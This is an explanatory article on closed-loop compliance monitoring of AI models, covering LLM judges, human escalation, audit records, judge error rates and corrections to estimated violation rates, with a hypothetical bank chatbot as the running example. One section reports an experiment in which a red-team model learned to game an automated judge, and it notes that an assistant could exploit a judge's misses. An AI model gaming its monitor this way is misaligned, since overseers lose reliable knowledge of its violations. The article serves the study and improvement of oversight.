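# Closed-loop AI compliance systems that combine automated safety scoring, human review and verifiable records

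## How a closed compliance loop works

A closed-loop compliance system is a way to check whether an AI model follows written rules while in use, and to make changes when it does not. A program scores the model's outputs against the rules, and people review some of the scored cases. The loop is closed when someone uses the reviewers' findings to change the model, the rules or the scoring, and then tests the changed version. The organisation running the model keeps a record that others can check. A company that only monitors scores on a dashboard does not have a closed loop.

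Several people have arrived at roughly the same design under other names, and the phrase "closed compliance loop" has no single author or standard behind it. In a guest article for VentureBeat, Dhyey Mavani calls the design an "audit loop". Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls the principle "governance from metrics" and builds it into GovLLM, open-source software that keeps scoring models for compliance after their release. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for supervising AI assistants that coordinate medical care, has a "closed-loop measurement system". Many of these designs are proposals or early prototypes, and their details differ considerably, but the main parts recur.

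### One conversation, followed round the loop

A hypothetical bank has a chat assistant on its website. The assistant may explain financial products, but it must not give personal investment advice. It holds 100,000 conversations a month. An automated judge, in this example a second language model, scores each conversation after it ends and flags 4%, or 4,000. The bank's reviewers have time to read 2,000.

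*When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, explains how the UK distinguishes education, guidance, targeted support and advice. Education explains how things work, and guidance helps a person understand the options without telling them what to do. Targeted support, which firms have been allowed to offer since April 2026, means suggesting ready-made options to groups of customers in similar circumstances. Advice is a personal recommendation and is fully regulated. A chatbot can move through the whole range in one conversation, which makes the rule harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a customer asks about £20,000 in savings. The assistant explains what a share fund is and compares it with a savings account. When she presses it, it recommends a specific fund and says that, at her age and on her income, she should move most of the money there.

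The check on that reply starts from a policy, a written rule with a version number. "Do not give personal investment advice" is too broad to score directly, so the bank's compliance staff derive a criterion from it, which is a question that can be answered for a single output. Here the criterion is "Does the reply recommend a particular investment to this customer in light of her own circumstances?" The judge receives the conversation and the criterion and returns a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83. Because this is above the bank's threshold of 0.7, the judge flags the conversation.

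The next step is escalation, in which the judge hands a case to a person. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), which describes a scoring pipeline for chat assistants, treats automated scores as diagnostic signals and leaves low-confidence, safety-critical and high-impact cases to human reviewers. Dussert instead proposes that several judges score the same output and a person decide the cases where they disagree. In the bank's case, a reviewer reads the whole exchange, agrees that the last reply was personal advice, and has a colleague write to the customer to withdraw it. The judge flags twice as many conversations as the reviewers can read, so whether a reviewer sees this one is partly luck.

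The bank then stores what happened in its compliance record, including the versions of the policy and the assistant, the score, the reviewer's verdict and the letter. Investigators may need this record months later. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a similar bank, where a customer follows a chatbot's mortgage guidance and then learns from the underwriters that the product does not suit her. They argue that in many current deployments, investigators would have to search configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads to piece together which version she spoke to and who approved it.

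One bad reply may be a fluke, but if reviewers find forty like it in a month, nearly all after a customer has asked a second time, the assistant's instructions probably have a gap, and an engineer rewrites them. Before release, the bank runs the new version on those forty conversations. It also runs a larger set that the old version handled well, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else (regression testing). After release, the judge scores the next month's conversations against the same criterion so the bank can see whether the fix worked.

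### The fast loop and the slow loop

A closed compliance system has two loops. The fast loop checks one output at a time and lets it through, blocks it or escalates it. The slow loop changes the model, the judge, the threshold or the policy, and can take weeks.

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a control layer for companies' AI agents (programs that take actions such as sending email or changing a booking), gives the fast loop three outcomes: allow, review and deny. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds steering, in which the system nudges the agent towards a permitted action. It also distinguishes voluntary checks, which the agent may skip, from enforced checks, which every proposed action must go through before it can run, so only enforced checks support a guarantee. The invented bank's judge scores conversations after they end, so its fast loop can escalate but cannot block. To block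 a reply, the bank would have to place the judge between the assistant and the customer, which would add some delay to every message.

A system can also look safe by escalating too many cases. If it sent every case to a person, it would never wrongly allow anything, but a bank that can read only 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations couldn't use it. *VeriWeave Govern* therefore reports a false-review rate alongside its safety figures. This rate is the share of all cases that the system sent to people when it should have allowed them.

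The slow loop is slow because it needs human judgement about the rules themselves. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers an analogy from programming. In its inner loop, a machine tests one candidate program after another against a specification, at machine speed, provisionally treating the specification as correct. In its outer loop, a person observes how the software behaves in use and revises the specification as often as human attention allows. When candidates fail repeatedly, the case moves to the outer loop because the specification may be at fault. The bank's forty similar replies should move to the slow loop for the same reason. The policy stays fixed while the judge is scoring, but a pattern across many scores gives people a reason to doubt the policy, the judge or the assistant.

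Part of the search for such patterns could be automated. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes software that analyzes enforcement logs, flags policies that produce too many false alarms or that users routinely bypass, and recommends changes.

Feeding the scores back into the model requires more care. *ClinGuard* keeps its critic outside the process that optimises the assistant. Before any update goes live, it requires regression tests and a period in shadow mode, in which the new version runs on real inputs but its outputs affect nobody. An experiment in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this caution. A model was trained to pose as a customer and lead a flight-booking assistant into breaking its rules, with an automated judge supplying part of the reward. One rule required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before it booked or changed anything.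 Under one of three training methods, the judge's count of violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed rule-based check confirmed none of them. The model had learned to trigger false positives from the judge. In this experiment the tester trained against the judge, but an assistant trained against one could also learn to exploit its errors, by giving rule-breaking advice that the judge misses.

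### Why a single audit goes out of date

The older way to check compliance is to examine a system at one date and issue a conclusion, which may be sound on that date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that the conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because companies adjust the models and the surrounding software, and users change their habits. Dussert calls the belief that a compliant system will stay compliant the "compliance fiction", and points out that a system can stop complying even if the model does not change. The bank's assistant could pass every test in January and fail in March, when customers with a tax deadline start asking questions that nobody had thought to include in the tests.

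*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates how fast assurance decays at three levels. It decays fastest for the model's behaviour, since new ways of getting round safeguards keep appearing. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and lines of responsibility more slowly still. These ratings are the judgement of people who study auditing, and no one has measured the rates. The ordering is still plausible, since Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, which would put about three releases between one annual audit and the next.

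Periodic audits remain useful alongside a closed loop. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose matching checks to how quickly their subject changes, with deep reviews of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour. Monitoring can also become outdated. In its October 2026 observations on firms' use of AI, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority noted that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

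### Where the idea came from

Accountants worked on the same problem decades earlier. Companies had begun to keep their books in large databases, and annual audits found errors long after they happened. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the concept of continuous auditing to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, was developing such a system at about the same time. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) discusses an implementation in large databases, but CFO's *The Never Ending Audit* (2002) reported that the system was tested for four years and never entered service.

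Continuous auditing has no standard definition. Minkkinen and colleagues build on one describing an electronic system that checks defined objects against preset criteria in nearly real time and reports exceptions to the auditor. They applied this idea from accounting to AI and found that few existing AI auditing frameworks were directly suitable for it. They also expected it to suit a company's internal auditors better than outside ones, because it needs constant access to the system. Some checks are harder to automate in AI than in accounting. A database can settle whether a customer has paid an invoice in full, but deciding whether a reply amounts to personal advice takes interpretation, and the automated judge can get it wrong.

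*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is still in development. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together form a "transparency trail". The method borrows from aerospace, where engineers trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and from medical devices, whose makers must keep a history of every design decision. The audit can lead the company to abandon the product. Otherwise it normally ends at launch, whereas a compliance loop operates mostly after launch.

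*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) responded to companies publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not check. It called for verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out false and whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. "Our assistant is responsible" does not qualify, but "In March, fewer than 1% of conversations contained personal advice as version 3 of the policy defines it" does if someone kept the evidence. The report recommended audit trails and outside audits, among other mechanisms, but acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

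### How an automated judge can be wrong

A judge can err by flagging a compliant case (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a real violation (a miss). Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, so it falls as misses rise. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that the judge leaves unflagged, so it falls as false alarms rise. Neither figure is enough on its own, since a judge that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

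The judge in the flight-booking experiment came uncomfortably close to that. Mishra and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on four rules that require some interpretation, such as one on disclosing internal pricing.

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a violation | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| People found no violation | 121 | 44 | 165 |

The judge's sensitivity was about 90% (38 of 42), but its specificity was only about 27% (44 of 165), and roughly three of every four flags were false alarms. Both labellers were authors on the paper, but they agreed almost perfectly, so unclear rules probably don't explain the judge's errors.

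Other judges seem to do far better. *CompliBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot breaches of company guidelines in customer dialogue, reports that one judge in its own pipeline agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 assistant turns. But the pipeline rewrote any turn the judge rejected until the judge accepted it, so the sample presumably held few flagged turns or none. The judge's acceptances were therefore usually right, but the figure doesn't measure what share of all violations it would catch. Overall agreement is a weak measure wherever violations are rare, because a judge that never flagged anything would still agree with people most of the time.

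The bank's figure of 4% is therefore a poor measure of its violation rate, because it counts false alarms as well as real violations and leaves out the violations that the judge missed. To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the bank needs a calibration set, a batch of conversations that people have labelled. The set must include some conversations that the judge did not flag. Unless the bank hires more reviewers, reading these will take up part of the existing review capacity of 2,000 conversations a month.

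## Turning rules into automated scores

A judge's score can be no better than the criterion it is based on. The bank's compliance staff turned the rule "do not give personal investment advice" into one question about one reply. Many rules need several questions, and whoever writes the questions has to decide what the rule means in cases its drafters never considered. A score of 0.83 therefore depends partly on those decisions, even though it looks like a measurement.

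### From a rule to questions

GovLLM, Dussert's open-source software, illustrates the process in detail. It has five criteria: transparency, human oversight, data privacy, non-manipulation and prompt injection (text planted in a request to make a model ignore its instructions). Each is too broad for a single answer, so Dussert wrote four yes-or-no questions for each, drawing on the EU's AI Act, French data protection rulings and security guidelines. The four transparency questions cover whether the response poses as a human expert, whether it states its limits, whether it separates facts from estimates and whether, on health, legal or financial matters, it tells the user to check with a professional.

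Some cases are easy to score. When a user asks about taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant, a response that claims to have checked the interactions and found no major problem fails all four questions. A harder case is a summary of a bank's annual report that gives last year's results and the growth the bank expects in the same confident tone. Dussert fails it on admitting limits and on separating facts from forecasts, but passes it on the last question because a summary isn't a personal financial decision. A financial regulator might well disagree. Dussert wrote the questions and labels without outside experts, and accepts that specialists could contest them.

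Conditional rules can lose even more. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tests judges on instructions to workplace software and leaves out every rule of the form "if X, do Y". When Y is missing, a judge that sees only the output can't tell whether the model broke the rule or X was never true. Suppose the bank must mention free debt advice to any customer it has registered as financially vulnerable. The transcript doesn't show who is registered, so the criterion must either use the customer's file or cover only customers who mention their debts, which is narrower than the bank's actual rule.

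### What code can check exactly

Some rules don't need a language-model judge. A few lines of code can check whether a reply is under 200 words, follows a required format or contains a risk notice word for word, and will give the same answer every time. Shergadwala proposes two tiers, in which code checks everything it can verify exactly and a language-model judge handles only questions of meaning, such as whether the tone is constructive.

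The experiment behind this advice used two simulated HR tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four language models produced 320 outputs from 80 made-up employee profiles. The same models then judged every output 90 times, with their randomness setting at zero, and gave a reason for each yes or no. On average, a judge's repeated verdicts matched more than 99% of the time.

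The judges' reasons were far less stable. Shergadwala grouped equivalent reasons and measured how often a judge gave its most common one. The figure was about 19% when judges checked whether a review stayed within 200 words, because they kept reporting different word counts for the same text. It was about 96% when they checked whether the review named at least two project examples.

A text has only one word count, so most of the reported counts must have been wrong. The verdicts may still have been right, since 185 and 192 are both under 200. Wrong counts are a danger when a text is close to the limit, and in the compliance record, where a reviewer would find a precise figure that no one had counted. Reasons that change between runs are less worrying on questions of style. When asked whether a career statement felt action-oriented, a judge gave its most common reason only 35% of the time,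 but it may be right both times if it cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next.

Code can also help with rules about the order of events, such as "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, split the work for such rules. A language model labels each step with simple facts, such as "large transaction" or "authorised by a person". A program then applies the rule, written in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The transaction rule becomes:

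always (large transaction → authorised)

After each step, the program works out what the remaining steps must satisfy for the rule to hold. If a large transaction goes through without authorisation, no later step can repair the breach, so the program reports a violation and the step that caused it. Otherwise, it carries the rule forward to the next step.

Writing a rule this way can expose a gap in it. Alamdari and colleagues give another example, a rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. No finite record can show that a company broke this rule, because it could still pay later. The rule needs a deadline before anyone can check it.

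Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on logs from simulated truck deliveries, cooking tasks and science experiments. When a program handled the logic, small models that only labelled events matched or beat much stronger models that judged whole logs. The language models also became less accurate at reasoning about sequences as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. The method's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are provably correct if every label is correct. For the bank, the payment system can reliably supply the label "authorised by a person", but "the reply recommended a fund" still needs a judge, and the logic won't correct a mistake in that label.

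*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses a similar division to label training data. A language model fills in ten attributes, such as whether a prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the attributes into a verdict. For instance, refusing a how-to request on a sensitive topic counts as a "justified refusal". Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute the verdict without calling the model again, which an ordinary judge does not allow.

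Recomputing a verdict doesn't show that the attributes were right, or that they captured what mattered. One attribute records whether a response contains useful information, but doesn't separate harmful instructions from a safe alternative. A safe and useful answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic would therefore count as "harmful compliance", and recomputing the verdict would repeat the error. The model also failed to produce usable attributes for eight of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm, where a missing label could matter most.

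### How GovLLM combines its scores

For questions of meaning, GovLLM relies on language-model judges. Each criterion gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the operator gives it a weight *w* according to its importance. The weights add up to 1, and the total score is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

GovLLM uses these scores to decide which models may answer which kinds of request. A new model starts in a test zone, where it answers a synthetic benchmark. If it scores high enough, a person must approve it before it enters production. GovLLM keeps scoring the model's responses in production. If the scores fall below the threshold, it quarantines the model, suspending it until someone has re-examined it. Among the approved models, GovLLM can send a request to the one with the best compliance score instead of the cheapest or fastest.

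GovLLM sends an output to a person for review when several judges' total scores for it differ too much. Dussert regards such disagreement as a sign that the rule may be unclear in that case, so a majority vote would lose useful information.

This part of the design has two weaknesses. First, GovLLM assigns each criterion to a single judge in production, so judges score the same thing only in a separate testing area. To use disagreement on live conversations, an operator would have to pay for several judges per criterion. Second, the formula compares the judges' totals, so opposite disagreements can cancel out. For example, privacy and transparency might have equal weights. If one judge passes a response on privacy and fails it on transparency, and another does the reverse, their totals match and nobody sees the case.

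### Why a total can hide a serious failure

The same cancelling happens within a single judge's scores. Suppose the bank uses five equally weighted criteria. A reply that scores 0 on personal advice and 1 on everything else gets the same total, 0.8, as a reply that scores 0.8 on all five, although the first broke the bank's most important rule and the second was a little weak throughout.

GovLLM sets a minimum score for each criterion. A model that falls below any of them can't receive requests for that use, whatever its total. Good conversations can still offset bad ones, however, because each minimum applies to the model's score for a whole use case. An assistant that gives flagrant personal advice in 1% of conversations and behaves perfectly in the rest would average 0.99 on that criterion. The bank also needs a minimum for each reply to catch those failures.

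*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scores each text on twenty safety principles, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical), and reports both the mean and the maximum because a mean can hide a single critical score. A text that scores 5 on one principle and 1 on the other nineteen has a maximum of 5 but a mean of 24/20, or 1.2, which looks almost harmless.

Their results show that averages can hide dangerous cases. The study compared the final answers of 15 models with the step-by-step reasoning preceding them. The largest average difference in severity was less than 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Yet the maximum scores revealed cases in which a model worked through dangerous details in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. A judge that sees only the answer would pass these cases, even if the reasoning is visible to users or stored in a log.

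Averaging across judges can hide a failure too. Li and colleagues use two judges and call a text unsafe if the judges' mean score on any principle reaches 4. If one judge gives a 5 and the other a 2, the mean is 3.5 and the text passes. Dussert would send a split like that to a person.

Using the maximum produces more false alarms. Suppose each of twenty criteria has a specificity of 99% and their errors are independent. The chance that a fully compliant reply passes all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the system would flag about 18% of compliant replies. For the bank, that would mean around 18,000 conversations a month, nine times what its reviewers can read. A sensible compromise is to use the maximum only for the few rules where a single breach is serious, and the total for the rest.

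### How GovLLM's small judges performed

Dussert tested four judges on 49 labelled cases, ten for each criterion except prompt injection, which had nine. All were small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ran on a laptop. Dussert chose them so that an operator would not have to send private data to an outside company. Dussert ran each judge on the cases three times, with the four questions in a different order each time.

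| Judge | Agreement, original order | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion) | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so the largest of the four did hardly better than chance. Mistral's figure for each criterion was also the same in all three orders, which could mean that its judgments are stable or that it gives nearly the same answer to every case.

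For the others, order alone could change the result a great deal. Phi-4-mini matched the privacy labels 77.5% of the time in the original order and 52.5% in the shuffled one. Gemma lost 25 points on transparency but gained almost 14 on privacy, so no single order would suit every judge. Dussert puts the margin of error for one criterion at around 30 points either way because there were so few cases, so although the study can show that order matters, it can't reliably identify which judge is best at privacy.

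Other details of format mattered too. When the judges had to answer "true" for compliant and "false" for a violation, they tended to answer "true" even for violations. Asking them to look for violations first helped. When Dussert offered two options labelled A and B instead, the judges tended to pick A.

Some judges also gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts, such as writing that a response did not signal its limitations and then marking it compliant. A program can find such cases without human labels by looking for words such as "fails" or "missing" beside a passing verdict, though it also flags innocent phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms". On a separate benchmark, between 2.5% and 6.5% of each judge's entries had missing or contradictory parts. Even coherent reasons are only weak evidence that a score is correct. Mistral's reasons clearly supported its scores about 93% of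 the time, the highest rate of the four judges, a pattern Dussert describes as "eloquent but wrong".

Averaging all four judges gave 61.8% agreement, worse than Phi-4-mini alone. Assigning each criterion to the judge that had done best on it gave 72.6%, but Dussert picked those judges using the same 49 cases, so part of the gain is probably luck. Adding five labelled examples per criterion to the judges' instructions raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of them and barely changed it for Qwen.

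Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement among judges identifies legally unclear cases. On one prompt, Phi-4-mini scored a response 0 and Qwen scored it 1. With judges this weak, such a split may only mean that one of them made a mistake. And if all four judges share a blind spot, they will agree and no person will see the case.

### Why stronger judges give mixed results

Stronger models can do much better than this. Li and colleagues used two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, as judges. Three people also scored 80 samples on the same twenty principles. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a final answer was unsafe averaged 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people. For the reasoning, the averages were 0.71 and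 0.62.

On this task, an automated judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. This is good evidence for using one, but it comes from only 80 samples. People may also disagree with each other because the principles are vague, and a judge can match their level of agreement without being right.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found that stronger models did badly at scoring safety. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and three trained annotators scored 242 customer-service conversations, about half from telecoms and half from retail. The table shows average scores, using the first annotator's scores to represent the human annotators.

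| | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms: safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecoms: safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Telecoms: turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Retail: safety of irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: safety recall | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Retail: turn efficiency | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Automated judges and human annotators roughly agreed on how efficiently the agent handled a call, but they disagreed widely on safety in telecoms. The choice of annotator doesn't explain this disagreement, since all three annotators gave scores of at least 0.79 for irreversible actions in telecoms.

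Singh and colleagues blame the wording of the criteria. When a customer has a locked SIM card, the safe course is often for the agent to transfer the call to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky action and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. The annotators could tell from the situation that the transfer was correct. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by rewriting the criteria.

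The retail evidence is weaker because the gap was much smaller and, in one set of conversations, an annotator's safety recall was lower than GPT-4.1's. Some of the annotators' figures are also odd. One telecoms average for safety recall is 1.04, but recall normally means the share of real events that a rater finds, which can't exceed 1.

The two studies can both be right because they set different tasks. Li and colleagues asked how harmful a piece of text was and gave the judge a description of every level from 1 to 5. The safety scores in the call-centre study depended on whether an action was appropriate after a long exchange, under criteria that didn't settle the key case. The studies also used different statistics. Li and colleagues compared individual scores, while Singh and colleagues compared averages, which can reveal a consistent bias but can't show whether a judge and a person agreed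 on a particular call. Like the call-centre scores, the answer to the bank's question about personal advice depends on what the customer said earlier, so good results on harmful text would not be enough to trust a judge with it.

### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A company can easily test a judge's consistency by running it again on the same cases, with no human labels. But repetition only averages out random errors. If the bank's judge treats "people in your position should move most of their savings into this fund" as general education, it will probably do so every time, and a hundred identical verdicts would make the mistake look correct. Measurement researchers distinguish reliability, getting the same result again, from validity, measuring the right thing. Shergadwala's 99% figure measures reliability, and he acknowledges that a model can be consistently wrong.

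Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models available in April 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. In each judgment, the judge chose the better of two answers. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge should favour each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, at 0.992 out of 1, but its choices were 19 percentage points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points from an even split. Newer and larger models generally had less of this bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split, and GPT-5.4 was off by about 8 points.

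The judges in this test showed almost no preference for longer answers, which had been an earlier concern. But a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and close to last on one with objectively correct answers. The bank therefore can't choose a judge from a public ranking and assume that it will recognise personal advice.

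*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of validity. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning and change it when a small edit alters that meaning. For example, the bank could take a compliant reply that says "some savers choose this fund" and reword it without changing the sense, which should leave the verdict the same. Changing only that phrase to "you should choose this fund" should then flip the verdict. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 on stability, the paper reports a stability of 0.945 but a responsiveness to real changes of only 0.319.

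They also found that predictors using only the surface form of the text could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An automated judge can therefore match people's labels fairly often without measuring what those people were assessing.

Kappa removes some of the flattery from raw agreement. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

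κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The flight-booking judge raised many false alarms and matched the human labels on 82 of 207 cases, or 39.6%. Chance would produce about 34.1% agreement, given how often the judge and the human labelers each reported a violation, so kappa is only about 0.08.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure. On the preference benchmark, judges with raw agreement of around 85% had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if a third of verdicts matched by chance, kappa would be about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap.

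Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. On one of Shergadwala's questions, repeated verdicts matched 99.8% of the time but kappa was only 0.52. Nearly every verdict was the same, so the agreement expected by chance was already very high and a few differences lowered kappa sharply. The bank would have the same problem, because most of its conversations are compliant. A single number also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. The flight-booking judge's kappa of 0.08 suggests that it is nearly useless, yet it missed only four violations. If the bank worries most about missed violations, it would learn more from sensitivity and specificity, reported separately for each criterion.

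## Estimating the true violation rate from imperfect scores

The bank's flag rate of 4% would match its true violation rate only if the judge's false alarms and misses happened to cancel out.

When violations are rare, false alarms usually distort the estimated rate more than missed violations do, because the judge sees far more compliant cases than violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. If the true share is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant content, about half of its flags are false alarms. Missed violations can also be the larger source of error. The judge in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026)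 raised at most three false alarms in 200 checked cases but missed far more real violations, so the paper reports its measured rate of 10.91% as a minimum.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the bank knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate the true violation rate from the flag rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated judges.

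Let *r* be the true violation rate and *p* the flag rate. The judge flags a share of the violations equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the compliant cases equal to 1 − specificity:

p = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives:

p = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

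Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is then 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. The judge catches about 2,050 violations, misses 510 and raises 1,950 false alarms. Nearly half its flags are wrong, even with a specificity of 98%. With these error rates, the flag rate overstates the violation rate whenever the true rate is below about 9% and understates it above that.

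The answer depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the flag rate at 4% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.8% | 3,040 | 760 | 960 |
| 98% | 2.6% | 2,050 | 510 | 1,950 |
| 97% | 1.3% | 1,040 | 260 | 2,960 |
| 96% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Lowering specificity by one point halves the estimate, and lowering it by two reduces it to zero. At 95% specificity the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any observed match rate below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero. Such an estimate means only that false alarms could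 account for all the flags, which may still include real cases.

When an automated check flags nothing, *p* is zero and the formula can't return a positive rate, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case in an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated pass/fail check failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to stalled replies and a few hard-coded tests, so none of those notes could make a conversation fail.

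### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its calibration set, and the result inherits the uncertainty in both. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where *n* is the number of conversations the judge scored, *m₁* the number of labelled violations, *m₀* the number of labelled compliant cases, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity:

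variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the calibration set has 50 violations, of which the judge flags 40, and 500 compliant conversations, of which it flags 10. These counts give the 80% and 98% used above. Yet the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, puts the true violation rate between about 0.7% and 4.1%, or between about 700 and 4,100 violations a month at the bank.

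About 95% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so the bank needs more labelled compliant conversations, even though the aim is to count violations. Scoring more conversations would hardly help. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion and set Pinterest's labelling budget by the number of compliant items needed.

The same uncertainty affects claims that a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) first converts the limit into a flag rate. For a claim that fewer than 3% of conversations contain personal advice, the threshold is the flag rate that a true rate of exactly 3% would produce, which is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.03, or 4.34%. The bank's 4% is below this, but the method then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty, so that the chance of approving a system that is over the limit is at most 5%. With the calibration set above, the threshold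 falls to about 3.3% and the bank can't make its claim. If the bank knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 4.2% and it could. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap", and found it for every practical method they compared.

A compliance record that contains only a flag rate can't support a claim about how often violations occur. It also needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of labelled cases used to estimate each, and the resulting interval for the violation rate. It should keep the raw rate too, because a later reader may have better estimates of the judge's errors and could redo the correction. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task, uses a judge that flags too much. It reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a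 check on how much judge error could matter.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's violation rate without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People and the judge both score the same random sample, and the average difference between their scores estimates the error in the judge's rate. Suppose the bank's reviewers spend their whole month on 2,000 conversations drawn at random, flagged or not. They find violations in 50 (2.5%), while the judge flags 78 (3.9%). The judge's rate is 1.4 percentage points too high on the sample, so the bank subtracts that from the 4% the judge flagged in the other conversations and gets 2.6%.

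A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)

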